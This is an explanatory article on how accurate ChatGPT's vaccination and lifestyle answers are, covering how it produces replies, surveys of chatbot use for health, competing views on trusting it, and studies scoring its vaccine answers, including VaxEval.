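# How reliable ChatGPT is on vaccination and lifestyle, and where its answers come from

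## How ChatGPT produces a health answer, and who asks it

ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. A user types a question and gets a written reply. Many of the questions are about health, such as whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, how much protein an older runner needs, or whether a nightly glass of wine does harm. Since 2023, researchers have tested the replies on vaccination and lifestyle (diet, supplements, exercise, smoking, alcohol, sleep and similar habits), with conflicting results. The results conflict partly because of how ChatGPT produces its replies, since two replies with the same wording can have different origins.

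### From training text to a reply

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model takes a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to every token, which may be only a piece of a word). The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that does follow. The penalty is 3.9 for a probability of 0.02 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. After each batch of predictions, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

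The model behind ChatGPT learns claims about vaccines from its training text, not from facts entered by hand. If that text contains the claim that a flu shot cannot cause flu often enough and in enough wordings, the model's parameters come to favour it. They would come to favour a false claim in the same way if it were common and seldom contradicted. The model can reproduce some passages nearly word for word, but it has no record of which page a claim came from.

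OpenAI describes its training data only in broad terms. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document from December 2025, lists publicly available internet text, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. On vaccines, this presumably includes health agencies' pages, journal abstracts, forum arguments and anti-vaccine sites, in proportions that outsiders cannot see. More recent documents do not obviously give more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and nearly thirty on how well people can monitor the model.

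After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about measles, it may write three more questions, as if continuing a list of frequently asked questions. So OpenAI trains it further on human ratings. In the usual method, people compare or score several replies to the same prompt, a second program learns to predict their scores, and further training makes the language model more likely to give replies that would score well. For health, some of the people giving feedback are doctors. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries between them, had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years. Their feedback shaped, among other things, how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to follow up with a clinician.

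Ratings of this kind probably improve the manner of ChatGPT's answers more than their accuracy. A doctor can quickly see whether a reply tells the parent of a feverish newborn to seek help now. Checking a figure for a vaccine's effectiveness takes longer, and a busy rater may miss a wrong one if it is stated fluently.

### Two routes to the same sentence

ChatGPT's model writes its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so the same question can get differently worded answers. If the system doesn't look up any pages, it answers from memory, using only what the model retained from training. The training data for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, stopped in August 2025, according to an OpenAI release note reposted by devicebase, a website about devices and software. Any answer GPT-5.2 gave from memory would therefore miss a change made to a vaccine schedule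 that autumn.

When ChatGPT searches the web, it turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches some of the pages that come back, and adds extracts from them to the model's input. The model then writes token by token as before, but the extracts influence the probability of each token. The reply usually includes links. Users can request a search, or the system can start one on its own.

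ChatGPT could not search the web when it launched. OpenAI gave paying users a browsing feature in 2023, withdrew it for part of that summer, and launched ChatGPT search for subscribers on 31 October 2024. Free users with an account got search that December, and everyone else in February 2025. Most tests from 2023 therefore assessed answers ChatGPT gave without searching, even if their titles refer only to "ChatGPT".

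If someone asks ChatGPT, "Can the flu shot give me the flu?", the reply might begin, "No. The flu shot contains no live virus, so it cannot give you the flu." The same words could come from either of two sources. The model may have produced them from its training data, where thousands of pages make the point in nearly those words, or the system may have just fetched a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and given the model an extract containing the same sentence.

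The visible clues help less than one would expect. A link shows that the system fetched a page; it does not show that the sentence came from there, because the model might have written the identical sentence without it. In the other direction, an answer from memory can include the words "according to the CDC" simply because those words often stand next to such claims in the training data. A cited source, in other words, is whatever page or paper the answer names or links to, and it may or may not be where the answer came from. (Whether the linked pages support the sentences beside them is a further matter, and researchers have measured it separately.)

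Since October 2026, ChatGPT can also combine the two routes in a single reply. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still using tools such as search, then add further findings without another prompt. The first lines of a reply about shingles vaccination might therefore come from memory and the later ones from a web page, with nothing in the text to mark the change. The voice version gives a small cue by speaking short phrases while it searches.

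For flu shots, it matters little whether ChatGPT answers from its training data or from a web search, since both lead to the right answer. It matters more when the evidence or official advice has changed since the training data ended, because a search can correct an outdated answer. A search that turns up a poor page can also introduce an error that the model would not otherwise have made.

### The models in use, and ChatGPT Health

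OpenAI often replaces the model behind ChatGPT. Users on the free plan had at least four default models in under a year: GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, GPT-5.5 Instant by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna from 6 August, and GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the August change. Names such as Luna and Sol indicate a model's size and price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Luna as the fast, cheap model and Sol as the flagship, though a stronger model, Astra, has since taken the top place.

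ChatGPT's free plan and its paid Go plan come with Luna, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise come with Sol. Plus subscribers had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat from 7 October. On 24 November, OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat, with improvements that included web research (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). GPT-6.2 Astra is for professional work and programming, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. So a student on the free plan and a Plus subscriber who ask ChatGPT the same vaccine question in December 2026 will probably get replies from different models.

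ChatGPT can now also use some users' own medical data in its answers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, at first for a small group from a waiting list. Users could connect medical records (in the United States only), Apple's Health app, and services such as MyFitnessPal, which logs food, and ask how their cholesterol was trending or how to approach diet and exercise. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that it would not train its main models on conversations there.

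Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the separate Health space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone planning dinner might mention an allergy, for example, without switching to that space. In July OpenAI therefore opened Health to adult users across the United States and let ChatGPT draw on the connected data in any conversation, by default after a permission prompt. In November, according to the Chinese edition of OpenAI's release notes, the company extended Health to Android phones and to "dots", agents that work in the background for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Without being asked, a dot can suggest a new time for a missed workout or use connected records to remind its owner of preventive care.

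Personal data can make an answer fit the user better, for example when a reply about protein powder takes account of a kidney condition. But the general claims in that reply, such as how much protein is too much, still come from the model's training or from a web page, and OpenAI warns that the records themselves may be incomplete or out of date. Researchers who test a blank account may also get different answers from those a person with ten years of connected records receives.

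### How many people ask, and what each survey counted

Estimates of the share of US adults who use AI chatbots for health information range from about a fifth to a third. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, put it at 32%, and a later KFF poll (KFF, 2026) put it at 29%. West Health (2026), a non-profit group that works with the polling company Gallup, reported one in four, or more than 66 million people. A Pew Research Center survey, published as *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), found 22%, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). OpenAI's own figures are worldwide and far larger. The numbers differ partly because they count different things.

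| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | February–March 2026 | US adults who said they had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year | 32% |
| West Health and Gallup | October–December 2025 | US adults who said they had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | Published June 2026 | US adults who said they use AI tools for health information at least monthly | 29% |
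| OpenAI | January 2026 | People worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health or wellness in a week | Over 230 million |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | People who turn to ChatGPT with health-related questions in a week | Over 300 million |

A quarter of adults using AI for health in a month is compatible with a third using it in a year. KFF's own two figures are harder to reconcile. If 29% use it every month, as in the June poll, the yearly share ought to be well above the 32% found in March, because the remaining 71% in June includes people who use it "occasionally". Growth over the spring may explain some of the gap, and people also report how often they do things imprecisely. The March poll reached 1,343 adults, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, which leaves a margin of error of at least two and a half points either way. Gallup's sample was about four times as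 large. Differences of a few points between these polls don't mean much, but the upward trend is clear enough, since KFF's monthly figure was 17% two years earlier.

All of the surveys rely on what people remember and admit, and they count any chatbot, not only ChatGPT. OpenAI based its January figure on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed, so it doesn't depend on memory, but the company has not said what counts as "health and wellness". A request for a low-salt recipe might or might not be included. In August OpenAI's Japanese edition of the GPT‑5.6 announcement put ChatGPT's total audience at one billion people a week, which would mean that roughly three users in ten ask about health in a given week. Most of them do not ask often. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the industry newsletter Fitt Insider, gave a figure of 40 million people a day in January.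 Over a week, that makes 280 million daily visits by 230 million people, an average of about 1.2 days each.

Most people who ask a chatbot still consult doctors. *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, from the policy group Texas 2036, cites the March KFF data, in which 80% of adults had sought information from a health professional in the past year. AI use was higher among the uninsured (40%, against 31% of the insured) and slightly higher among people under 30 (36%). EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* reports that among recent users in the Gallup survey, 71% wanted a quick answer, 59% had looked for guidance before an appointment and 56% after one, though some were also avoiding the cost of a visit. PBS News (2026) reported on Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about any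 symptom instead of calling her doctor.

KFF found that people who use AI chatbots or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This does not show that ChatGPT causes those beliefs, because the finding groups chatbots with social media, a very different medium, and people who already distrust official advice may look elsewhere more often.

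### How researchers usually test the answers

Most published tests follow one pattern. Researchers collect questions, often a few dozen or fewer, from agency web pages, common myths or the things patients ask in clinics. They enter each question into ChatGPT once and save the reply. Two or more experts then mark every reply against official guidance, a clinical guideline or their own judgement, either on a scale from accurate to inaccurate or with points out of five. The main result is the share of replies that pass.

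If 46 of 50 replies pass, the pass rate is 92%. Even if the 50 questions were a random sample of what people ask, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Test questions are rarely a random sample. A list of famous myths is probably easier than the questions of a pregnant woman with an autoimmune disease, because the training data contain many rebuttals to famous myths.

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), which corrects the observed agreement, p₀, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ. If two raters agree on 90% of the replies and each passes 90% of them, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate. When nearly every reply passes, two experts can agree on most replies overall and still disagree about most of the replies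 that at least one of them failed.

OpenAI tests its models differently, using realistic conversations in an evaluation called HealthBench. For each conversation, physicians write a rubric listing what a good reply should contain or avoid. The company reported in July that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version. HealthBench is closer to real use than a list of myths, but its rubrics reward clear communication, attention to context and timely referral as well as accuracy, so a rising score does not measure how often ChatGPT gets a vaccine question wrong.

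## Four views on trusting ChatGPT for health information

A higher HealthBench score will reassure only people who share OpenAI's idea of a good answer, and many do not. Most vaccine researchers who have written on the subject consider ChatGPT a useful aid if experts supervise it. Nicholas Tiller, Timothy Caulfield and their colleagues think it is unfit for the public to use alone, because it is confidently wrong on the topics where people are most easily misled. Other critics accept that most answers are right but object that nobody can check where they came from. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., values AI because it can contradict official experts. These positions overlap, and one Italian team argued for two of them in the same paper.

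### A useful aid if experts supervise it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, Deiana, Dettori and colleagues (2023) at the University of Sassari in Sardinia put eleven common misconceptions about vaccines to ChatGPT, and two experts gave the replies an average score of about 85%. They argued for using ChatGPT because of its reach as well as its accuracy. It answers immediately and in plain language, and its free version lets even poor patients get information they could otherwise struggle to find. They thought such models could quickly transform how doctors and agencies communicate medical knowledge if experts evaluated the models and trained them on controlled medical information.

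They wanted supervision because readers without medical training can't tell which part of an answer is wrong, and because people tend to trust something that writes like a person. Only one of the two experts who marked the answers found a significant difference between the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, and the authors concluded that even specialists may disagree about such answers. This supports their first reason, since a parent reading an answer at home has much less knowledge to judge it with.

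Heidi Larson and Leesa Lin of the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reached a similar view by considering vaccine hesitancy. The term usually means delaying or refusing vaccination when it is available, but in *Generative artificial intelligence can have a role in combating vaccine hesitancy* (BMJ, January 2024), they treated it as a state of indecision that varies with the place, the time and the vaccine. Fact-checkers work slowly, and false claims continue to influence people after a correction. A large language model can go through social media posts, health forums and news reports much faster, identify what worries a particular group, and help health officials write a reply in a suitable tone. It could also produce frightening or angry messages against vaccination, which spread easily, so Larson and Lin want AI to add to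 human expertise, not replace it.

Larson and Lin declared that their research group had received grants from the vaccine makers GlaxoSmithKline and Merck for work unrelated to the article. The grants are no reason to reject their argument, but they may matter to the vaccine-hesitant people the two hope to reach.

Hang Lu of the University of Michigan has studied how a model can adapt corrections of vaccine myths to a reader's personality, such as their level of extraversion. Interviewed in *Vaccine information* (Finnegan, 2025), Lu described AI as an assistant that can amplify good public health messages, but warned that using its output without review could reinforce misinformation.

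Much of this argument concerns professionals. A health agency that drafts a leaflet with ChatGPT can have a doctor read it before publishing it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a booster gets the reply directly, so any expert supervision has to happen earlier, when the company builds the model, or later, when the person sees a doctor.

OpenAI presents its health features as supporting care from clinicians, "not replacing" it, and suggests using them for everyday questions, following patterns over time and preparing for appointments. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, an OpenAI spokesperson said newer models are more reliable than older ones because they more often ask follow-up questions, look up recent research and direct users to a professional. These are sensible improvements, but they don't mean that an expert checks each reply before the user reads it.

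### Confidently wrong where people are easily misled

Tiller, Caulfield and five co-authors tested ChatGPT and four other chatbots in February 2025 on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They chose these fields because misinformation is common there and affects everyday behaviour. According to BMJ Group's April 2026 press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they judged half of the answers problematic, meaning a lay reader who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment.

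Their explanation starts with the training data, which include question-and-answer forums and social media. The scientific part usually covers only free-to-read articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. The mixture is probably worst on subjects such as muscle-building supplements, where sellers and enthusiasts write a lot.

Tiller's group also found that the chatbots answered with certainty and few caveats, and marked them down for presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if they were equally well supported. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and ChatGPT refused none. So a reader who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge, as one reasonably might with a doctor, will be misled when the answer is bad. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* quotes the group's conclusion that continued deployment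 without public education and oversight "risks amplifying misinformation". The group calls for education, professional training and regulation, but not a ban.

Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, took no part in the research but also thinks chatbots are weak where good information is scarce. He told reporters that current chatbots mostly match patterns, so they can fill gaps between the data they have but cannot go beyond that data (The Nightly, *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*).

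Parts of this case are out of date. Tiller's group wrote that chatbots do not by default consult current data and do not reason or weigh evidence. ChatGPT now often searches the web unprompted, and the models of late 2026 can reason. But a model that reasons well can still start from poor text, and a confident tone is a problem whenever the answer is wrong, even if that is rare. The group also acknowledged that it wrote its questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which may have exaggerated how often people receive it.

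### Accurate on average, with sources nobody can check

Deiana and colleagues also made an early complaint about sources, writing that ChatGPT does not make clear where it gets its information and that this could be a problem, especially for people investigating scientific questions. They criticised "black boxes", simplified constructs in scientific models that leave out the details of the underlying mechanism, but applied this criticism to ChatGPT only by implication. They said more directly that the quality and accuracy of its training data are unknown, although the tool can only be as trustworthy as that data.

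By 2025, co-author Marco Dettori was more worried about how people see the answers. He told Finnegan (2025), in *Top marks for AI in tackling vaccine myths*, that growing trust in these tools may lead people to assume the output is neutral and fact-checked, even when it rests on "probabilistic inference and unverifiable sources". *Trust, truth and transparency*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated information about surgery, attributes this problem to the design of language models, which puts plausible wording ahead of factual accuracy.

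Suppose ChatGPT answers nine out of ten questions about supplements correctly. A runner who asks about creatine has no way to know whether the answer is one of the wrong ones. If the runner could see where the claim came from, they could find out who wrote it, when, and whether the writer was selling creatine. Average accuracy is useful for choosing between chatbots, but it does little to help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

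Researchers have a related difficulty, because they give a correct reply full marks even if it depends on one good page that ChatGPT happened to fetch that day. The same question could easily get a wrong reply next month.

Patients do trust doctors who cannot name the study behind their advice, but a doctor can lose their licence, and the patient can go back and ask why. ChatGPT will also give an explanation when asked, but it generates that explanation in the same way as the answer it is supposed to justify.

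Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found chatbots' information hard to trace, although web links ought to answer part of this complaint. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, they put common questions about a wrist injury to several chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5, and also found the information hard to read.

### A way to contradict official experts

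Kennedy, who has questioned vaccines for many years, made his case on 29 September 2026 at a summit of his movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA). He argued partly on practical grounds that a patient's medical record may run to a thousand pages, which a doctor cannot read in a six-minute appointment but AI can. *Whopper of the Week* (2026), by Defend Public Health, a campaign group that opposes him, quotes him as saying that AI could therefore give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The group replied that information is only one element of care.

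Kennedy also said that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them fact-check medical advice for themselves, and that officials could never again dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. He gave the example of someone saying that a vaccine will prevent infection and transmission, or that you need it to protect your grandmother, when "A.I. may say it actually doesn't do that" (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

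This view has some merit, because health agencies simplify, sometimes change their advice late, and do not always make clear how strong the evidence is. A patient who can ask for the evidence in plain language is better placed than one who is given only a slogan. Kennedy's spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, put it more mildly than he did, saying that AI would help people understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

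The vaccine example is weaker, because the right answer depends on the vaccine. The protection Covid-19 vaccines give against infection fades within months, so it would be wrong to promise without qualification that they prevent transmission. Two doses of measles vaccine protect about 97% of people from the disease, and someone who does not catch measles cannot pass it on to a grandmother. A good chatbot should distinguish between vaccines, which would correct both an official who overstated the case and a politician who dismissed it.

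Several medical experts think Kennedy has misunderstood the AI he is recommending. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), Zeke Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says AI aggregates the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expects it to strengthen medical professionals' recommendations more often than the contrarian views Kennedy favours.

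Some of Kennedy's allies objected because OpenAI was among the summit's sponsors. Robert Malone, a critic of mRNA vaccines who has served on a federal panel under Kennedy, called the event "classic pay-to-play". Relying on OpenAI to check health information is at least awkward for people who distrust drug companies because of their commercial interests, since OpenAI has commercial interests too. Kennedy also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. If Kennedy reported this accurately, Altman wants doctors to consult AI even though OpenAI's product pages tell users to rely on doctors.

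### Where the four views part

The Sassari team's 85% and the 50% from Tiller's group conflict less than they seem to, since Tiller's group found that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Defenders of supervised use can fairly object that a test designed to provoke errors does not measure ordinary use. A good answer from Tiller's side is that people who have read a false claim online often ask questions that assume it, so leading questions are ordinary use for the people most at risk.

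The two camps also differ over how much error to accept. Marcos Fernández-Pichel of the University of Santiago de Compostela told Finnegan that 10–15% of the models' responses in his study were inaccurate, which he thought was too high for medical information. He also found the models' answers more focused than search engines' cluttered results. An error rate that seems unacceptable when the models are compared with doctors can seem tolerable when they are compared with a web search.

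Expert approval covers only the text the expert read, and ChatGPT may write something different for the next person. Deiana and colleagues expected its answers to become more reproducible as OpenAI updated its models, while Tiller's group acknowledged that rapid change might make its findings out of date. Instability would do the most damage to Kennedy's argument, because he speaks of what "A.I." may say as though it gave a single answer. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, a vaccine sceptic and a worried grandparent could each find confirmation of what they already believed.

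**Whether anyone can know the sources.** Supporters of expert oversight can reply to the complaint about sources that a doctor can check a statement about measles against a guideline without knowing where the model got it. This is convincing for the leaflet, which a doctor reads before it goes out. It helps much less with the creatine question, because the runner has no guideline to hand and may not know which one to look for.

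**Who counts as an authority.** The first three camps mostly accept the scientific consensus as the test of a right answer. The Sassari experts, for instance, graded ChatGPT's answers against the World Health Organization's. Kennedy wants AI to be able to overrule the officials who speak for that consensus. The critics of untraceable answers also dislike taking claims on trust, but they can reply that a chatbot with unknown sources is one more expert that people have to trust. Kennedy's side can answer that patients already follow much official advice without seeing the evidence, and that a chatbot will at least discuss the evidence when asked. That argument is harder to make for America.gov, the chatbot that the White House launched on the day of his speech, because its health answers, as Gounder points out, cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

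**What users do with the answers.** OpenAI and the supporters of supervised use picture someone who reads a reply and then talks to a doctor, while Tiller's group pictured someone who acts on the answer alone. OpenAI can say that its newer models refer people to professionals more often, and Tiller's side can reply that this does little when the rest of the answer sounds certain. Kennedy's remarks could apply to either kind of user, since a patient can take a second opinion back to the doctor or use it to avoid going.

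## How accurate ChatGPT is on vaccination

In tests since 2023, ChatGPT has rebutted familiar vaccine myths very reliably. It has made more mistakes when the answer depended on a person's age, the gap between doses or whether they were pregnant. Nearly all the tests used models that OpenAI has since replaced, so the size of that difference today is less certain.

### The first tests, in 2023

For *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy*, from February 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT about vaccine conspiracy theories a few months after its release. They entered each claim twice. Its replies rejected the claims that Covid-19 vaccines carry microchips for controlling people and that safety data are often fabricated.

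Deiana and colleagues published their test that July. They took the eleven misconceptions from a World Health Organization (WHO) page that the CDC originally wrote in response to worried parents. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid one on GPT-4. The two experts, who also co-wrote the paper, rated every answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, clarity and exhaustiveness. They knew which model had written each answer, which may have raised GPT-4's scores.

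Most of the mistakes were in the details. GPT-3.5 was wrong about how polio spreads. When asked whether vaccines can cause the disease they protect against, GPT-4 wrongly gave the hepatitis B and HPV (human papillomavirus) vaccines as examples of live attenuated vaccines, which contain weakened but living virus. One expert took a point off for correctness, and the other gave the answer full marks. The error matters more than a single point suggests, because only a live vaccine could, in principle, give someone the disease, and the question was about that risk.

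GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 at explaining why doctors combine some vaccines in one injection. The experts objected that the reply said combining vaccines can reduce side effects without mentioning that combinations sometimes increase them. For example, the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine can cause seizures brought on by fever.

Both models scored worst on the question "What about hepatitis B? Does that mean the vaccine didn't work?", which makes little sense without the question before it on the WHO page. When the researchers asked the two questions in order in the same chat, the answers improved considerably, so the lowest scores in the study partly reflect how they asked the question.

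### What "85.4% accurate" means

The 132 scores (eleven questions, three qualities, two models and two experts) average about 3.42. Deiana and colleagues divided this by the maximum of 4 to get 85.4%. But their scale starts at 1, so an answer that both experts considered wrong, unclear and incomplete would still score 25%.

The formula in their methods section would have avoided this:

(score obtained − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) × 100

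With the unrounded mean, the printed formula gives (3.417 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 80.6%. This is about five points lower than the result from the simple division that was actually used. The difference is modest here but grows as the marks fall. A mean of 2 would be 50% by simple division and 33% by the printed formula. Leaving out the hepatitis B question raises the simple-division result to 89.8%.

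Both figures are averages, and two-thirds of the marks are for clarity and exhaustiveness, so neither shows what share of the answers a reader could rely on. For correctness alone, both experts gave the full 4 points to 7 of the 22 answers (32%) and at least 3 points to 19 (86%). The share of correct answers could therefore be reported as 32% or 86%, depending on whether an answer with a small error counts as correct.

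### Fifty Covid questions, and fifteen from Singapore

For *Chatting with ChatGPT to learn about safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (2023), Antonio Salas and colleagues asked ChatGPT the 50 questions most often received by their hospital in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, a WHO collaborating centre for vaccine safety. According to Taylor & Francis' *ChatGPT is Debunking Myths on Social Media Around Vaccine Safety, Say Experts*, the questions covered myths, such as the vaccine causing Long Covid; false reasons to avoid vaccination, such as breastfeeding; and real reasons for caution, such as inflammation of the heart muscle.

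Experts rated 85.5% of the responses accurate and the other 14.5% accurate but with gaps. Since 85.5% of 50 responses is not a whole number, the figure presumably averages several experts' ratings. Unlike Deiana's figure, it is a proportion of ratings, and the two match by coincidence.

The Spanish group judged none of the answers wrong, but "accurate with gaps" is a generous rating for an answer to someone asking whether they should avoid a vaccine. If that person has a heart condition, the missing information could be the part that applies to them. The group also found that ChatGPT's answer could change when they repeated a question a few seconds later. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Accurately Handles Questions About Vaccine Hesitancy* (2023) adds that several of the study's authors disclosed ties to the pharmaceutical industry.

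*Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?* (Koh, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test. On 18 October 2023, the team, infectious disease doctors at the National University Hospital in Singapore, asked GPT-3.5 fifteen questions modelled on doubts they hear from the public. Two of them checked the replies against the recommendations of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. The paper uses no scoring scheme and gives no percentage, so its value is in the individual cases.

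GPT-3.5 did well on myths. Its reply about autism traced the scare to Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 study. Its reply about egg allergy and flu shots explained where the worry came from and why it no longer holds for most people. Its answer was weaker when a man who said he was 28 asked why he should have the HPV vaccine. The reply correctly listed the cancers the vaccine prevents in men and told him to talk to a healthcare provider, but it didn't take his age into account. The US committee recommended the vaccine routinely only up to age 26. From 27 to 45, it left the decision to patient and doctor, depending partly on the patient's sexual health and practices.

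In another reply, GPT-3.5 firmly and correctly denied that companies test mRNA vaccines on human embryos, but it did not explain which vaccines involve foetal cell lines (laboratory-grown cells descended from foetal tissue). Someone with a religious objection probably cares more about the cell lines.

### VaxEval: 1,886 questions and thirteen models

A few dozen questions are too few to compare topics. Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, built a much larger test called VaxEval, with 1,886 multiple-choice questions on 14 vaccines. Leesa Lin co-wrote both this paper and the *BMJ* article on AI and vaccine hesitancy.

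The team took 918 of the 1,340 English questions from material by health authorities such as the WHO, the CDC and UNICEF. They had GPT-4 turn each question and its official answer into a multiple-choice item with one right option and three wrong ones. A public health expert then removed bad items. The other 422 questions came from questionnaires that researchers had used to test people's knowledge of vaccines. The 250 Spanish and 296 Chinese questions came from health authorities' material in those languages.

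Chen and colleagues tested seven models in October 2024 and six in July 2025. They asked every question in a fresh session, once on its own, once after worked examples, and once with an instruction to reason step by step. A model scored a point only for choosing the right option. The four OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The table gives the percentage of right answers by topic.

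| Topic | Share of questions | All 13 models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myths and corrections | 7.4% | 93.0 | 88.3 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| Prevention and behaviour | 4.4% | 90.0 | 85.0 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| Regulation and monitoring | 2.9% | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 87.0 |
| Effectiveness | 14.9% | 86.3 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| Safety and side effects | 12.5% | 85.0 | 78.0 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 86.0 |
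| Cost and access | 3.6% | 82.6 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Types and basic facts | 11.0% | 82.5 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 |
| Dosing and recommendations | 41.7% | 82.5 | 72.4 | 84.5 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| All questions | | 84.9 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 90.3 | 87.4 |

The models answered 93.0% of myth questions correctly, their best result, and 82.5% of dosing questions, one of their worst. Guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, so these percentages, like Deiana's, make the models look better than they are. Rescaling them with the printed formula, using 25% as the lowest score, gives about 91% for myths and 77% for dosing.

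Once Chen and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the questions, those about dosing were not significantly harder than those about effectiveness, safety, cost or basic facts. The myth questions stood out as easier than most others.

GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the thirteen models, and its scores on myths and dosing differed by only about five points, compared with sixteen for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.5, released nine months later, did worse than GPT-4o on most topics, mainly because it answered only 76.0% of the Spanish questions correctly.

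The models were more accurate on some vaccines than others. They averaged 90.5% on flu, 89.5% on hepatitis A and 88.4% on HPV, but 77.7% on the pneumococcal vaccines and 76.4% on dengue. For RSV, a respiratory virus that is most dangerous to babies and older people, the average was 80.6%. The article's text also gives 67.4% for RSV, but the thirteen individual scores average 80.6%. GPT-4 scored only 61.5% on RSV, while GPT-4o scored 87.4%. The first RSV vaccines were approved in 2023, after GPT-4 was released, so GPT-4 had little chance of learning the recommendations for them. There were fairly few RSV questions, so the exact scores are uncertain.

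Chen and colleagues suggest that models do better on widely discussed vaccines because these appear more often in the training data. This is plausible, but another likely reason for the poor pneumococcal result is that several vaccines are in use, and which one a person needs depends on age, medical conditions and earlier doses.

### Does the language matter?

Across all the models, the average score was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 45.5% of the Chinese questions right, and without it the gap between English and Chinese falls from six points to about three.

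The sets also contained different questions, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. In English, questions from questionnaires were harder for the models than those from health authorities, and the Spanish and Chinese sets had no questionnaire items. When Chen and colleagues compared only the questions from authorities, the odds of a right answer were nearly 40% lower in Spanish and Chinese than in English. They then translated 100 questions to get the same set in all three languages, and found little difference between languages for either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The answers that did differ were mostly to questions about safety and dosing.

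That is reassuring for someone who asks GPT-4o a standard question in Spanish. It is weaker evidence for questions about local rules, because a translated set of general questions would tend to miss them.

Telling the models to reason step by step lowered their average score from 84.8%, for the bare question, to 77.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from Spanish, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 70.6%. In English, the instruction raised the score by about a point. Chen and colleagues think the extra steps gave the models more chances to misapply a rule, but that should have lowered the English score too. A problem with the Spanish prompts, or with picking the chosen letter out of long Spanish replies, seems at least as likely. The finding probably has little bearing on the models of late 2026, which developers have trained to reason.

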